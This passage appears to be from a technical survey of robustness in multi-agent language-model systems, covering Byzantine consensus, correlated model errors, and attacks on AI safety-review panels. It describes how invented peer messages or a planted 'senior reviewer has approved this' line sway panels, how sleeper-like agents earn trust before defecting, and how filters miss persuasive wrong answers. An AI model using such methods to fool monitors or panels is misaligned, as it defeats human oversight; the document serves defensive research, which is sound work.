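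Zheng and colleagues report that this works with six "Byzantine" members out of seven, or 85.7%, far beyond the one-third limit. But their Byzantine members were weaker models trying to answer correctly. In the version that uses stated confidence, the honest member was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. On the mathematics questions in a complete network, where every member receives every other member's answers, 70% of the seven members' opening answers were right. Even if GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly, the six supposedly malicious members must have been right 65% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per subject, which they picked because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly.

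The experiment therefore shows that stated confidence can help a group find its most capable member. It did not do so reliably on the safety questions, where the same network chose the right answer only 30% of the time.

One corrupted member can sway the rule about as easily as one extreme value can distort a mean. Suppose 99 honest members give the right answer with a confidence of 0.95, and one corrupted member gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 1. In a complete network, all 99 adopt the wrong answer in the first step. An honest member would keep its answer only if it also claimed total confidence.

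A second version ignores members' stated confidence and estimates it from their internal activations, using a classifier trained on right and wrong answers. In those tests, only one member in seven was right at the start, yet the group chose the right answer every time. Activations are harder to fake than a stated number, but only if the developer runs the model. A corrupted member on somebody else's server could send false activations, just as it could send false probabilities in consensus sampling.

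### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, move the scoring from the sender to the receiver. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), works as follows:

1. Each member answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be right.
2. It sends the answer, but not the score, to its neighbours.
3. Each receiver scores the answers it gets. The prompt tells it to solve the problem itself first and then judge the proposed answer.
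4. The receiver considers only the answers that it scored below its own, and drops the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It reads the remaining answers, sorted from highest to lowest score, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.
6. The members repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

The developer sets F to the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any reliable member might have. Lee and colleagues count both liars and honest but weak models as unreliable. With seven members and six rounds, the method takes 91 model calls per question, because each member makes one call to answer and then two calls in every round, one to score and one to revise.

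They compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven. The corrupted members sent replies that a weak model had given to unrelated questions and, under CP-WBFT, reported a confidence of 1. The table gives the members' average accuracy before and after the exchange in a complete network.

| Questions | Honest members | Liars | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | Four GPT-5, two GPT-4o | 1 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
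| 100 problems from the MATH benchmark | Four GPT-4o-mini, two GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Four Qwen3-4B-Thinking, two Qwen3-4B | 1 | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | Four GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

These averages appear to include the liars, who are always wrong. On the commonsense questions, one liar in seven cut the honest members' accuracy from about 81% to 17% under CP-WBFT, which relies on stated confidence. Their accuracy stayed at about 81% under SAC, whose receiver-side scoring stopped the attack.

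It is less clear whether the exchange was worthwhile. In the HMMT-25 test, the four honest models solved every problem before the exchange, so a plain vote would have been right every time, by four to three. After six rounds of SAC, they were right 93% of the time. On the commonsense questions, the honest majority ended at 83.3%, about the same as one GPT-5 model alone. The exchange helped small models more. On a larger set of mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 68% to 72% for Qwen3-4B and from 42% to 55% for the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B. For strong models, a vote on the opening answers looks safer and certainly takes less computation.

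### What the filter lets through

Lee and colleagues prove that every answer a receiver keeps after filtering has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gave to any reliable member's answer. The reasoning is simple when the receiver is itself reliable. Any answer that it scored at or above its own meets the condition. If it keeps an answer that it scored below its own, it must have dropped F others with scores no higher. At most F neighbours are unreliable, so the kept answer and the F dropped ones include at least one from a reliable member.

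But the scores are the receiver's opinions, and the property says nothing about whether an answer is true. Take a complete network of four with F = 1, where the corrupted member has written a persuasive wrong answer:

| Answer from | Correct? | Receiver's score | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Yes | 0.65 | Kept |
| Honest neighbour 1 | Yes | 0.70 | Kept |
| Honest neighbour 2 | Yes | 0.60 | Dropped |
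| Corrupted neighbour | No | 0.90 | Kept and listed first |

The filter has removed a correct answer and put the corrupted one at the top of the list, with an instruction to prefer high scores. The proven property still holds, because both remaining neighbours scored above 0.60. Older filters of this type, which work on numbers, drop extreme values at both ends, but SAC drops only low scores, so it does not remove a corrupted model's answer that earns a high score.

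The property can also fail for weak honest members, which would benefit most from it. If such a member gives its own wrong answer a score of 0.2, a corrupted answer 0.3, and every reliable answer 0.9, the filter drops only answers below 0.2 and so keeps the corrupted one. The member would still see the reliable answers first.

The experiments did not test persuasive wrong answers. A capable model can easily reject a reply to an unrelated question, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only this kind of attack. They also warn that a member overconfident in its own wrong answer may discard the correct answers it receives. The deceivers in the Mixture of Agents experiments, which could invent studies about cactus soil, would be a much harder test. SAC also scores all the answers in one prompt to save calls, which might let a corrupted answer influence the scores of the others.

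Filters that look for unusual text have a related problem. Xu and colleagues tested attackers that gave the same verdict as the honest agents but corrupted the reasoning behind it. The honest agents' explanations differed more from one another than from the attacks. As a result, when limited to flagging 5% of honest answers, a filter based on similarity of meaning caught at most 8% of the attacks. A filter that compared wording caught 38% to 80%. Stricter rules for the form of the answer made the honest explanations about twenty times more alike, so the attacks stood out. A developer can apply such rules more easily when the answer is a number or a choice from a list than when it is an essay.

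### Who can hear whom

The network must also be well connected. If each member drops up to F neighbours, a member with only F neighbours may hear from nobody, and a sparse network may split into groups that don't hear from each other. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that group.

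A complete network of n members has a robustness of n/2, rounded up. Seven members give a robustness of 4 and allow F = 3, and no network of seven can do better. Three out of seven is more than a third, but this doesn't contradict Lamport and colleagues, because SAC doesn't guarantee that the honest members will reach the same answer.

In an (F + 1)-robust network, at least one member can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, after each member drops any F of its neighbours. That member may be corrupted, so Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the reliable members stay connected to one another does not follow.

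Suppose the six honest members of a complete network of seven are split evenly between two answers. Each scores the opposing answer low and drops the three neighbours who gave it, which F = 3 allows. The two camps no longer exchange answers, and only the corrupted member is in contact with both. It can keep the group divided by endorsing each camp's answer in its messages to that camp, much as the traitorous commander did with his two lieutenants. A shared message board would expose this, because both camps would see the contradictory endorsements.

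Lamport and colleagues also studied networks in which some members cannot message each other directly. Their method for unsigned messages needs many separate paths between members, so that traitors cannot control most of them. In the smallest possible group, of 3f + 1, every member must have a direct link to every other. With signatures, the loyal members only need to be able to reach one another through loyal intermediaries, since a traitor who relays a signed message cannot alter it. But a signature proves only who sent an answer, so it would not help a receiver in SAC judge whether the answer is right.

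### Scoring without a leader

Many server protocols have a leader that proposes a result for the others to accept or reject. A corrupted leader can waste a round, and several in a row can waste many, which uses a lot of computation when every round requires new output from language models. Jo and Park (2025) avoid this in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* by having no leader. Worker models write answers separately, and evaluator models score every answer on five criteria. The evaluators share their scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents a corrupted evaluator from sending different scores to different members. Each evaluator then combines the scores with the geometric median, and the highest-scoring answer wins.

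In a test on one question, eight honest evaluators were joined by a growing number of corrupted ones, who gave full marks to a corrupted worker's answer and zero to all the others. The group chose an honest worker's answer with up to six corrupted evaluators, and the corrupted answer with seven. Jo and Park describe this as the geometric median's theoretical limit, but seven out of fifteen is a minority, and by their own formula the geometric median tolerates seven. More likely, the corrupted evaluators could move the median far enough along a limited scale to change the winner before the median broke down.

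That attack was also easy to notice. The corrupted worker inserted advertisements and altered numbers, and no honest evaluator gave its answer more than 39 points out of 100. The same evaluators gave one wrong answer from an honest worker a combined score of 83, about five points below the winner. If a corrupted worker submitted an equally convincing answer, far fewer than seven corrupted evaluators could make it win.

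## One error or message that moves many members

The limits in earlier sections apply to the number of corrupted members, but an adversary may not need to corrupt any. It can pick a question that most honest members get wrong, or put a misleading text where all of them will read it.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers met this problem in ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority result. The Airbus A310's flap controls used two such programs and disconnected if the programs disagreed. The method should make a system much more reliable if the versions fail independently.

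Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at one American university and eighteen at another, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

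Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson found that the common faults they first analysed all occurred at both universities, and they did not think the specification had caused them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does with rounded numbers. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of these.

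Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average. By our calculation from the published counts, two or more programs in an average group of three would fail together on about 37 in a million, compared with about one if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not call it useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

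Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that extremely reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run once in a trillion, which is too rare for anyone to check by testing.

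### The same test with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models, run through five agent systems, with three programming languages, which gave 69 set-ups. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

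Failures still overlapped when the language or the agent changed. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 out of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The main mistake was in computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle.

Taking a majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One shared fault can explain almost all of the remaining failures. Suppose 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, which fits the published counts. Three programs picked at random then include at least two of the 18 about 31% of the time, which gives an average of about 131 failures.

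An adversary who can choose the input would do much better than these averages suggest. On random inputs, a vote of three fails about once in 7,600 cases, but on any of those 419 inputs, about 31% of the possible groups of three return a wrong result, even though nobody has tampered with a program.

### Language models that pick the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The restriction to joint errors matters because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

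| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, since two strong models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question count as sharing an error.

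Models from different companies can also be closely related. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer who put both in a panel would get hardly any new information from the second model.

More recent tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found 51 questions out of 1,000 that all nine judges got wrong. If the judges had erred independently, fewer than one such question would be expected.

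As with panels of judges, adding members does not remove a shared error. If each member is right with probability 0.8 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the share of correct votes is at least about 22 percentage points, however large the group, according to a formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). Even a huge group will therefore have a wrong majority on some questions.

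Shared errors also reduce the number of corrupted members that an adversary needs. Let c be the share of honest members' wrong votes that go to the answer the adversary backs. In a large group, the correct answer wins if

p(n − f) > f + c(1 − p)(n − f).

The table gives the corrupted share at which this fails.

| Share of honest errors on the adversary's answer (c) | Honest accuracy 80% | Honest accuracy 60% |
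|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.4% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| 87% | 38.5% | 20.1% |
| 100% | 37.5% | 16.7% |

The effect is large only when honest members are inaccurate. But high average accuracy gives little protection against an adversary who can choose the question. In the Colombian test of 15 models, wrong answers outvoted correct ones on 15.7% of questions, and an adversary who chose one of those questions would not need to corrupt any model.

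### Misspelled questions and 25 votes

An adversary who cannot find a suitable question may be able to make one by altering the wording. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, put altered maths questions to groups of 1 to 25 agents. The agents in each group were separate samples from the same model, and their most common answer became the group's answer. The study covered six open models and four sets of questions.

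Across all conditions, average accuracy rose from 65.8% with one agent to 77.4% with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five. Real misspellings collected from Wikipedia edits did the most damage, lowering accuracy by about eight percentage points at every group size. Even with 25 agents, the misspellings typically turned more than 10% of the group's correct answers into wrong ones. Random punctuation was less of a problem because groups of five to ten agents recovered most of the lost accuracy. The title's claim of a persistent gap therefore fits misspellings better than punctuation.

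Voting removes mistakes that vary from sample to sample, but a misspelling that changes the meaning of the question appears in every sample's prompt. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The altered text contained "The eats three" and "Width four". The model misread this as the ducks eating three eggs, left out the four used for baking, and answered $26 instead of $18.

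*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes how, as the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. An alteration that changes the most common answer can therefore hurt a vote more than it hurts a single sample. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and a misspelling lowers one sample's accuracy from 60% to 45%. The accuracy of 25 independent votes then falls from 85% to 31%.

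Alavi and colleagues did not test an adversary that adapts to the model's answers, or groups that mix different models. A mixed group might do better if its members misread different words.

### A safety panel and six invented peers

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave a panel a false message directly. The six reviewers were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and one each from Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. They judged 200 items from each of six safety datasets as safe or unsafe, and the panel flagged an item if at least four reviewers called it unsafe.

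Each reviewer judged every item twice, first alone and then after reading a message about six peers. In the main condition, all six peers gave the wrong answer, in lines such as "Ava: My current choice is A." In the control condition, all six abstained. The peers were text written by the researchers, not corrupted panel members, and the real reviewers never saw one another's votes.

The table shows how often reviewers and panels flagged harmless items. The last column is Hu and Qu's prediction for reviewers that err independently, each at its own rate.

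| Condition | Average reviewer | Panel | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six wrong peers | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

After the false message, the panel flagged all 1,483 harmless cases (including repeated runs of the same items). One was the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?", which all six reviewers, working alone, had called safe. Even among harmless items that a reviewer had first given a harm score of 0 out of 10, 85.7% became "unsafe".

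Silent peers also did a surprising amount of damage. On the three datasets with a breakdown by reviewer, OLMo called all 1,800 cases unsafe in this condition and Gemma called 1,776 of them unsafe, although about half were harmless. Because these two reviewers flagged nearly everything, only two of the other four had to agree for a majority. The comparison with silent peers measures the effect of the whole false message, including its names and wording, not the effect of the wrong answers alone. For a developer deciding whether to show reviewers a discussion at all, the relevant comparison is 100% with 21.6%.

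### Why voting amplified the shift

If each of six reviewers raises a false alarm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least four do so is

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

| Each reviewer's false-alarm rate | Panel's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% |
| 36.4% | 13.3% |
| 56.5% | 47.2% |
| 65% | 64.7% |
| 75% | 83.1% |
| 87.5% | 97.1% |

When the average reviewer's false-alarm rate is below about 65%, the panel's rate is lower still, but above that point the panel's rate is higher. The false message pushed the average reviewer past this point, so the vote made the result worse. This is the jury theorem in reverse, and it happens even if the reviewers err independently after reading the message.

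The formula gives 97.1% instead of 100% because it assumes all six reviewers have the same rate. An average rate of 87.5% leaves an average of 0.75 dissenting votes per item. The larger Qwen model, which the message had little effect on, probably cast most of them. If the other five flagged nearly everything, the panel always had the four votes it needed.

### What one false peer can do

Hu and Qu also varied how many peers gave the wrong answer. The table shows how often two reviewers then flagged harmless items they had called safe when alone.

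| Wrong peers | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 29% | 78% |
| 2 | 27% | 96% |
| 3 | 35% | 100% |
| 4 | 52% | 100% |
| 5 | 72% | 100% |
| 6 | 91% | 100% |

In both models, the rate rose before wrong peers formed a majority. The other two models, Gemma and Mistral, were at or near 100% throughout this test, so their results could not show a trend. Across all four models combined, one wrong peer raised the rate by about twelve percentage points.

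In a live discussion, a corrupted member could write such a line itself, and it would then gain more than its own vote. Suppose its message turns a share q of the honest votes that would have been correct. With two possible answers, the threshold for a majority vote becomes

f/n < 1 − 1/(2p(1 − q)).

If honest members are 90% accurate, the group tolerates a corrupted share of up to 44.4% when nobody reads the message. That limit falls to 30.6% if the message turns a fifth of the correct votes wrong, and to 7.4% if it turns two fifths. If it turns 44.4% of them, the limit is zero, and a message from outside the group can sway the decision without any corrupted members.

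One wrong peer changed about 24% of the safe verdicts that Qwen2.5-7B would otherwise have kept, and about 61% of Llama's. A limit on f therefore means little unless the developer also knows how strongly one member's output affects the others.

### Easier to block than to let through

The reviewers followed their peers much more readily when the peers called an item unsafe than when they called it safe. Reviewers that rated an item safe when their peers were silent switched 75.3% of the time when a peer called it unsafe. Those that rated an item unsafe when their peers were silent switched only 16.8% of the time when a peer called it safe.

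Part of this gap comes from Gemma and OLMo, which called almost everything unsafe when their peers were silent and never switched to "safe". Without those two, the rates are about 75% and 30%. Qwen2.5-7B followed 95.6% of the pushes towards "safe" and made about two thirds of all switches to "safe".

When the invented peers wrongly called harmful items safe, the average reviewer's rate of missing them rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Most reviewers resisted, and one compliant reviewer out of six rarely changes a majority. An adversary using invented peers could therefore make this panel block harmless content, which hurts liveness, much more easily than it could get harmful content through.

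A different message might get harmful content through. Hu and Qu replaced the peers with one "senior reviewer" who declared a harmful item safe. Among items that each reviewer had correctly flagged, this reversed 99.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts, 75.8% of Llama's, and about a third each of Gemma's and the larger Qwen's. Mistral and OLMo did not change their verdicts. Three "safe" votes are enough to stop this panel from flagging an item. If the reviewers switched independently at these rates, the panel would pass about 44% of the harmful items it had originally flagged unanimously.

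### Results for proprietary models

Hu and Qu ran the test with six wrong peers on four OpenAI models, using at most 40 harmless items per model and dataset. The table gives the share that changed from safe to unsafe.

| Model | BeaverTails | XSTest | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 78% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58% | 30% | 12% |

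With silent peers, the rates stayed below 10%. GPT-5.4 mini was the newest of the four and the only reasoning model, yet it was less resistant than GPT-4.1 mini on two of the three datasets. A developer can't assume that a newer model will resist. But three of the four are small models, so the largest models of 2026 may behave differently.

### One backdoor or one jailbreak

A backdoor and a jailbreak can both make a model misbehave when a certain text appears in its input, but a jailbreak can work on members that nobody has corrupted. A backdoor exists only in a model that somebody has tampered with, so its trigger doesn't affect the others. A jailbreak exploits a weakness that models may have acquired separately through similar training, so the same text can work on several of them.

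*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that a majority vote withstands an altered input if more than half of its members would each give the same correct verdict despite the alteration. In a group of five accurate members, a backdoor in one leaves four that can do this. A jailbreak that works on three of the five leaves only two, even though no member is corrupted (f = 0).

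If a jailbreak works on each of five members independently with probability 30%, it sways a majority 16% of the time, so voting roughly halves its success rate. At 70% per member, it sways a majority 84% of the time, so voting helps the attacker. If the members always failed together, the jailbreak would succeed against the group 30% or 70% of the time, the same as against one model.

Attackers can also try again. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 16% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 83%. If the members are public models, the attacker can test jailbreaks on them privately and send only one that works.

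A backdoor can act more like a jailbreak when members share an origin, for example if developers fine-tuned them all from the same backdoored base model.

### Choosing members that fail differently

Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that using models from different companies does little on its own to reduce shared errors. The most accurate models also make the most similar mistakes, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get a more varied group.

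Giving voters different instructions is an even weaker substitute for using different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) examined giving each voter its own strategy for competition mathematics, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, and concluded that this does not solve the problem.

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. For language models, this would mean testing candidate members on the same difficult questions and misleading messages, then choosing a group whose members seldom fail together. A simple program that checks a sum or a drug dose may add more protection than another language model, because persuasive prose cannot influence it.

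### Voting before discussion

The easiest way to keep a shared message from swaying a vote is to collect the votes before anybody reads it. In Hu and Qu's panel, reviewers' private votes produced false alarms on 21.6% of harmless items, compared with 100% after they read the message. Private votes do not remove errors that reviewers already share, which is why the rate was 21.6% instead of the 8.6% expected from independent reviewers.

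Correcting the votes afterwards is less reliable. Hu and Qu tried three follow-up prompts on Qwen2.5-7B. An instruction to think independently reversed 44% of the changed verdicts, a reminder of accountability reversed 28%, and a general call for vigilance reversed 19%. The ranking of the prompts varied with the dataset and with whether the model had been pushed towards "safe" or "unsafe".

Private voting also prevents members from learning from one another. As a compromise, members can record their votes, talk, and vote again. If the majority decision changes, the group can abstain or ask a person to decide. In this experiment, the majority decision would have changed on 78.4% of harmless items. The group would have avoided most false alarms but sent a large number of cases to people, so an adversary who only wanted to slow the system down would still have succeeded.

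Separate voting cannot protect members from a message inside the item they are judging. If a document under review contains the line "a senior reviewer has already approved this", every member will read it before its first vote. The developer can remove such lines if a filter recognises them, but otherwise the group depends on most members resisting the text on their own.

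## When most members are corrupted

Suppose six members vote on a request, three for "approve" and three for "reject". One camp is corrupted, and the honest camp's vote is right. The ballots are identical whichever camp is corrupted, so a rule that uses only anonymous ballots must approve the request with the same probability in both cases. Its chance of being right in one case therefore equals its chance of being wrong in the other, so it can't do better than a coin toss in both.

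The argument needs corrupted members that mirror the honest ones, unlike those in the simulations of reliable consensus sampling.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) extends the argument to groups in which corrupted members have the smallest possible majority. It considers rules that treat all members alike and all answers alike, and assumes that honest members all give the correct answer while corrupted members all give the same wrong one. No such rule can be right more than half the time against every corrupted minority and also be right at least half the time against that smallest majority. With five members, the proof is short:

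1. Three honest members vote "approve" and two corrupted members vote "reject". To withstand this minority, the rule must return "approve" more than half the time.
2. Now suppose that the three approvers are the corrupted ones. The ballots have not changed, so the rule still returns "approve" more than half the time, and it is now wrong.

A rule that treats approvals and rejections differently can avoid this. If a single "reject" blocks approval, one honest member can stop a bad request, but one corrupted member can also stop a good one. When most members are corrupted, a developer needs information beyond the votes to get both approvals and rejections right.

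### A short list and a few trusted answers

Even without that information, the group can use the ballots to narrow the choice. If at least 30% of the members are honest and agree, the correct answer gets at least 30% of the votes. At most three answers can get that many, so the group can return all of them. Computer scientists call this *list-decodable* learning. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies both this and a *semi-verified* version, in which a small amount of trusted data is used to identify the correct candidate.

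A small amount of trusted data may be enough to get accurate results when most members are corrupted. *A Data Prism* (2017) considers a group of workers, most of whom may be hostile, who each label a random selection of yes-or-no items. The number of verified items needed to label nearly all the others correctly does not grow with the total number of items. It depends on the share of reliable workers, the error rate the developer accepts, and the confidence required. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) also obtains guarantees with a hostile majority, for a different learning problem. When trusted data is used to choose from a list of candidate answers, the candidates have to be accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so the chosen answer was rough too.

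A guarantee that nearly all items will be labeled correctly is weak against an adversary who cares about one item, because a corrupted majority can mislabel that item and label the rest correctly.

### Weights from past answers

A group that answers many questions can learn which members to trust. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every member a credibility score that typically starts at 0.5, and update it after each question:

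1. A judge model gives the group's answer a reward r between −1 and 1. When the correct answer is available, the judge compares the two.
2. The judge reads the discussion and divides responsibility for the answer among the members. These contribution scores, c, add up to 1.
3. Each member's credibility is multiplied by 1 + ηcr, where η sets the speed of learning.

A member that talks the others into a wrong answer therefore has a high contribution and loses credibility. When members answer separately and a formula combines their answers, the method can use Shapley values to calculate contributions without the judge's opinion of who influenced whom. A member's Shapley value is the average change in the reward when its answer is added to each possible subset of the others' answers. For the next question, a coordinator model reads the members' answers and credibility scores, or a formula weights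 the answers by those scores.

The worked examples in Ebrahimi and colleagues' preprint fit a slightly different rule from the printed formula. That rule replaces c, a member's contribution, with c minus one fifth (the average share in a group of five), and η is about 0.1. In one example, the group was wrong and r was −1. Members with a contribution of 0.4 lost about 2% of their credibility, and members with a contribution of zero gained about 2%. Under the printed formula, the credibility of members with a contribution of zero would have stayed the same.

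The group learns slowly at this rate. Suppose three colluding adversaries share the blame equally for every wrong answer and two honest members get none. The group would have to be wrong 13 times before the honest members outweighed the adversaries in a vote weighted by credibility.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested groups of five small models, three of them instructed to introduce subtle errors, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows the accuracy when members exchanged answers over random links, and the gain in percentage points over the same coordinator without the scores.

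| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice maths (MMLU) | Competition maths (MATH) | Open research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 47.5% (+8) | 35.5% (+15) | 40.0% (+7) | 52.0% (+51) |
| Mistral, 7B | 12.0% (+6) | 21.0% (+9) | 11.5% (+5.5) | 86.0% (+14) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 75.5% (+10.5) | 43.0% (+25.5) | 65.0% (no figure) | 59.0% (+17) |

The scores helped this coordinator, but a plain majority vote did better still on GSM8K, even though three of the five voters were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer after the discussion. This made them much weaker than adversaries that always vote for the same wrong answer. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed at about 31% with anywhere from one to four adversaries, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

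The method relies on the judge to distinguish honest members from corrupted ones, so it is only as good as the judge's verdicts. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. They concede that a judge strong enough to grade difficult work might as well do it instead.

### Trust during a discussion

Credibility can also determine how much members listen to one another. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) use the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology to describe discussions among language models. Each member repeatedly mixes its initial opinion with its neighbours' current ones. They find that a single stubborn and persuasive agent can take over a group, and they propose reducing trust in likely adversaries as the discussion proceeds.

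A simple case shows how much this can achieve. Let honest members start with opinion 0 and corrupted members hold firm at 1. Each honest member gives weight g to its own initial opinion and the rest to its peers, with a share w of that trust going to corrupted peers. The honest opinions settle at

(1 − g)w / (1 − (1 − g)(1 − w)).

With three corrupted members out of five, equal trust in every peer makes w 0.75. If g is 0.2, the honest members end up at 0.75, well on the corrupted side. Cutting w to 0.15 lowers that to about 0.38. But if g is zero, they end up at 1 for any w above zero, and lowering w only makes them take longer to get there.

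### Behaving well until it matters

Ebrahimi and colleagues gave their adversaries hostile instructions from the first question, so they did not test the obvious way to beat a reputation system, which is to earn a good reputation first. They acknowledge that more sophisticated adversaries might escape detection.

Judging by the update rule, this strategy would work well. Three corrupted members that answer honestly for a hundred questions should have about the same scores as two honest members of equal ability. If the three then collude, they win the weighted vote as they would an unweighted one. At the learning speed estimated above, they can keep winning for about 13 questions, which is more than the one win that an adversary with a single important target needs.

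Some other systems reduce trust faster after a betrayal. *DynaTrust* (2026), which targets sleeper agents, raises trust slowly with good behaviour and cuts it sharply after one confirmed harmful action. This limits what a sleeper can do afterwards but doesn't prevent the first harmful action, and the feedback step in reliable consensus sampling has the same limitation. An adversary can also alternate good and bad behaviour so that its reputation recovers in between, which *DGTEN* (2025) calls an on-off attack. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) argues that its message filter and long-term records would expose agents that start out benign and later deviate, but these would not help if the filter missed a single decisive message.

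*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) tested attackers with a good record in a system that sends each task to the agent with the best reputation for it. In this system, success at one kind of task also adds somewhat to an agent's reputation for other kinds. An incompetent agent with 24 perfect results on other tasks, and none on the target task, was sent the target tasks. A "sleeper" that also had some genuine results on the target task was not, presumably because those results revealed its incompetence. A backdoored model would not have this problem, since it can be excellent at the target task until its trigger appears.

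*A Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Colluding Attack Defense System* (Oikarinen and Xing, 2025) combines credibility with spot checks to counter colluding voters. If a developer secretly checks one answer in twenty, a member that always lies has about a 90% chance of failing a check within 45 questions, while a member that lies only once has a 5% chance of being caught. Spot checks therefore work much better against habitual liars than against members that rarely lie, unless the developer concentrates the checks on the questions where a lie would do the most harm.

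### Taking turns on one solution

A vote discards the reasons behind each answer, and an honest minority may have the better reasons. *The Consensus Trap* tries to use them by having members write a solution together:

1. The members take turns in a fixed order. Each one reads the question and the unfinished solution, and adds up to 100 tokens.
2. They continue until the solution ends or reaches a length limit.
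3. The group writes five such solutions, and the most common final answer wins.

An honest member can point out an error before the answer is final, and every later speaker reads the correction. The method does not require identifying the honest members. It relies on members recognising good reasoning, as receiver-side scoring does in Self-Anchored Consensus.

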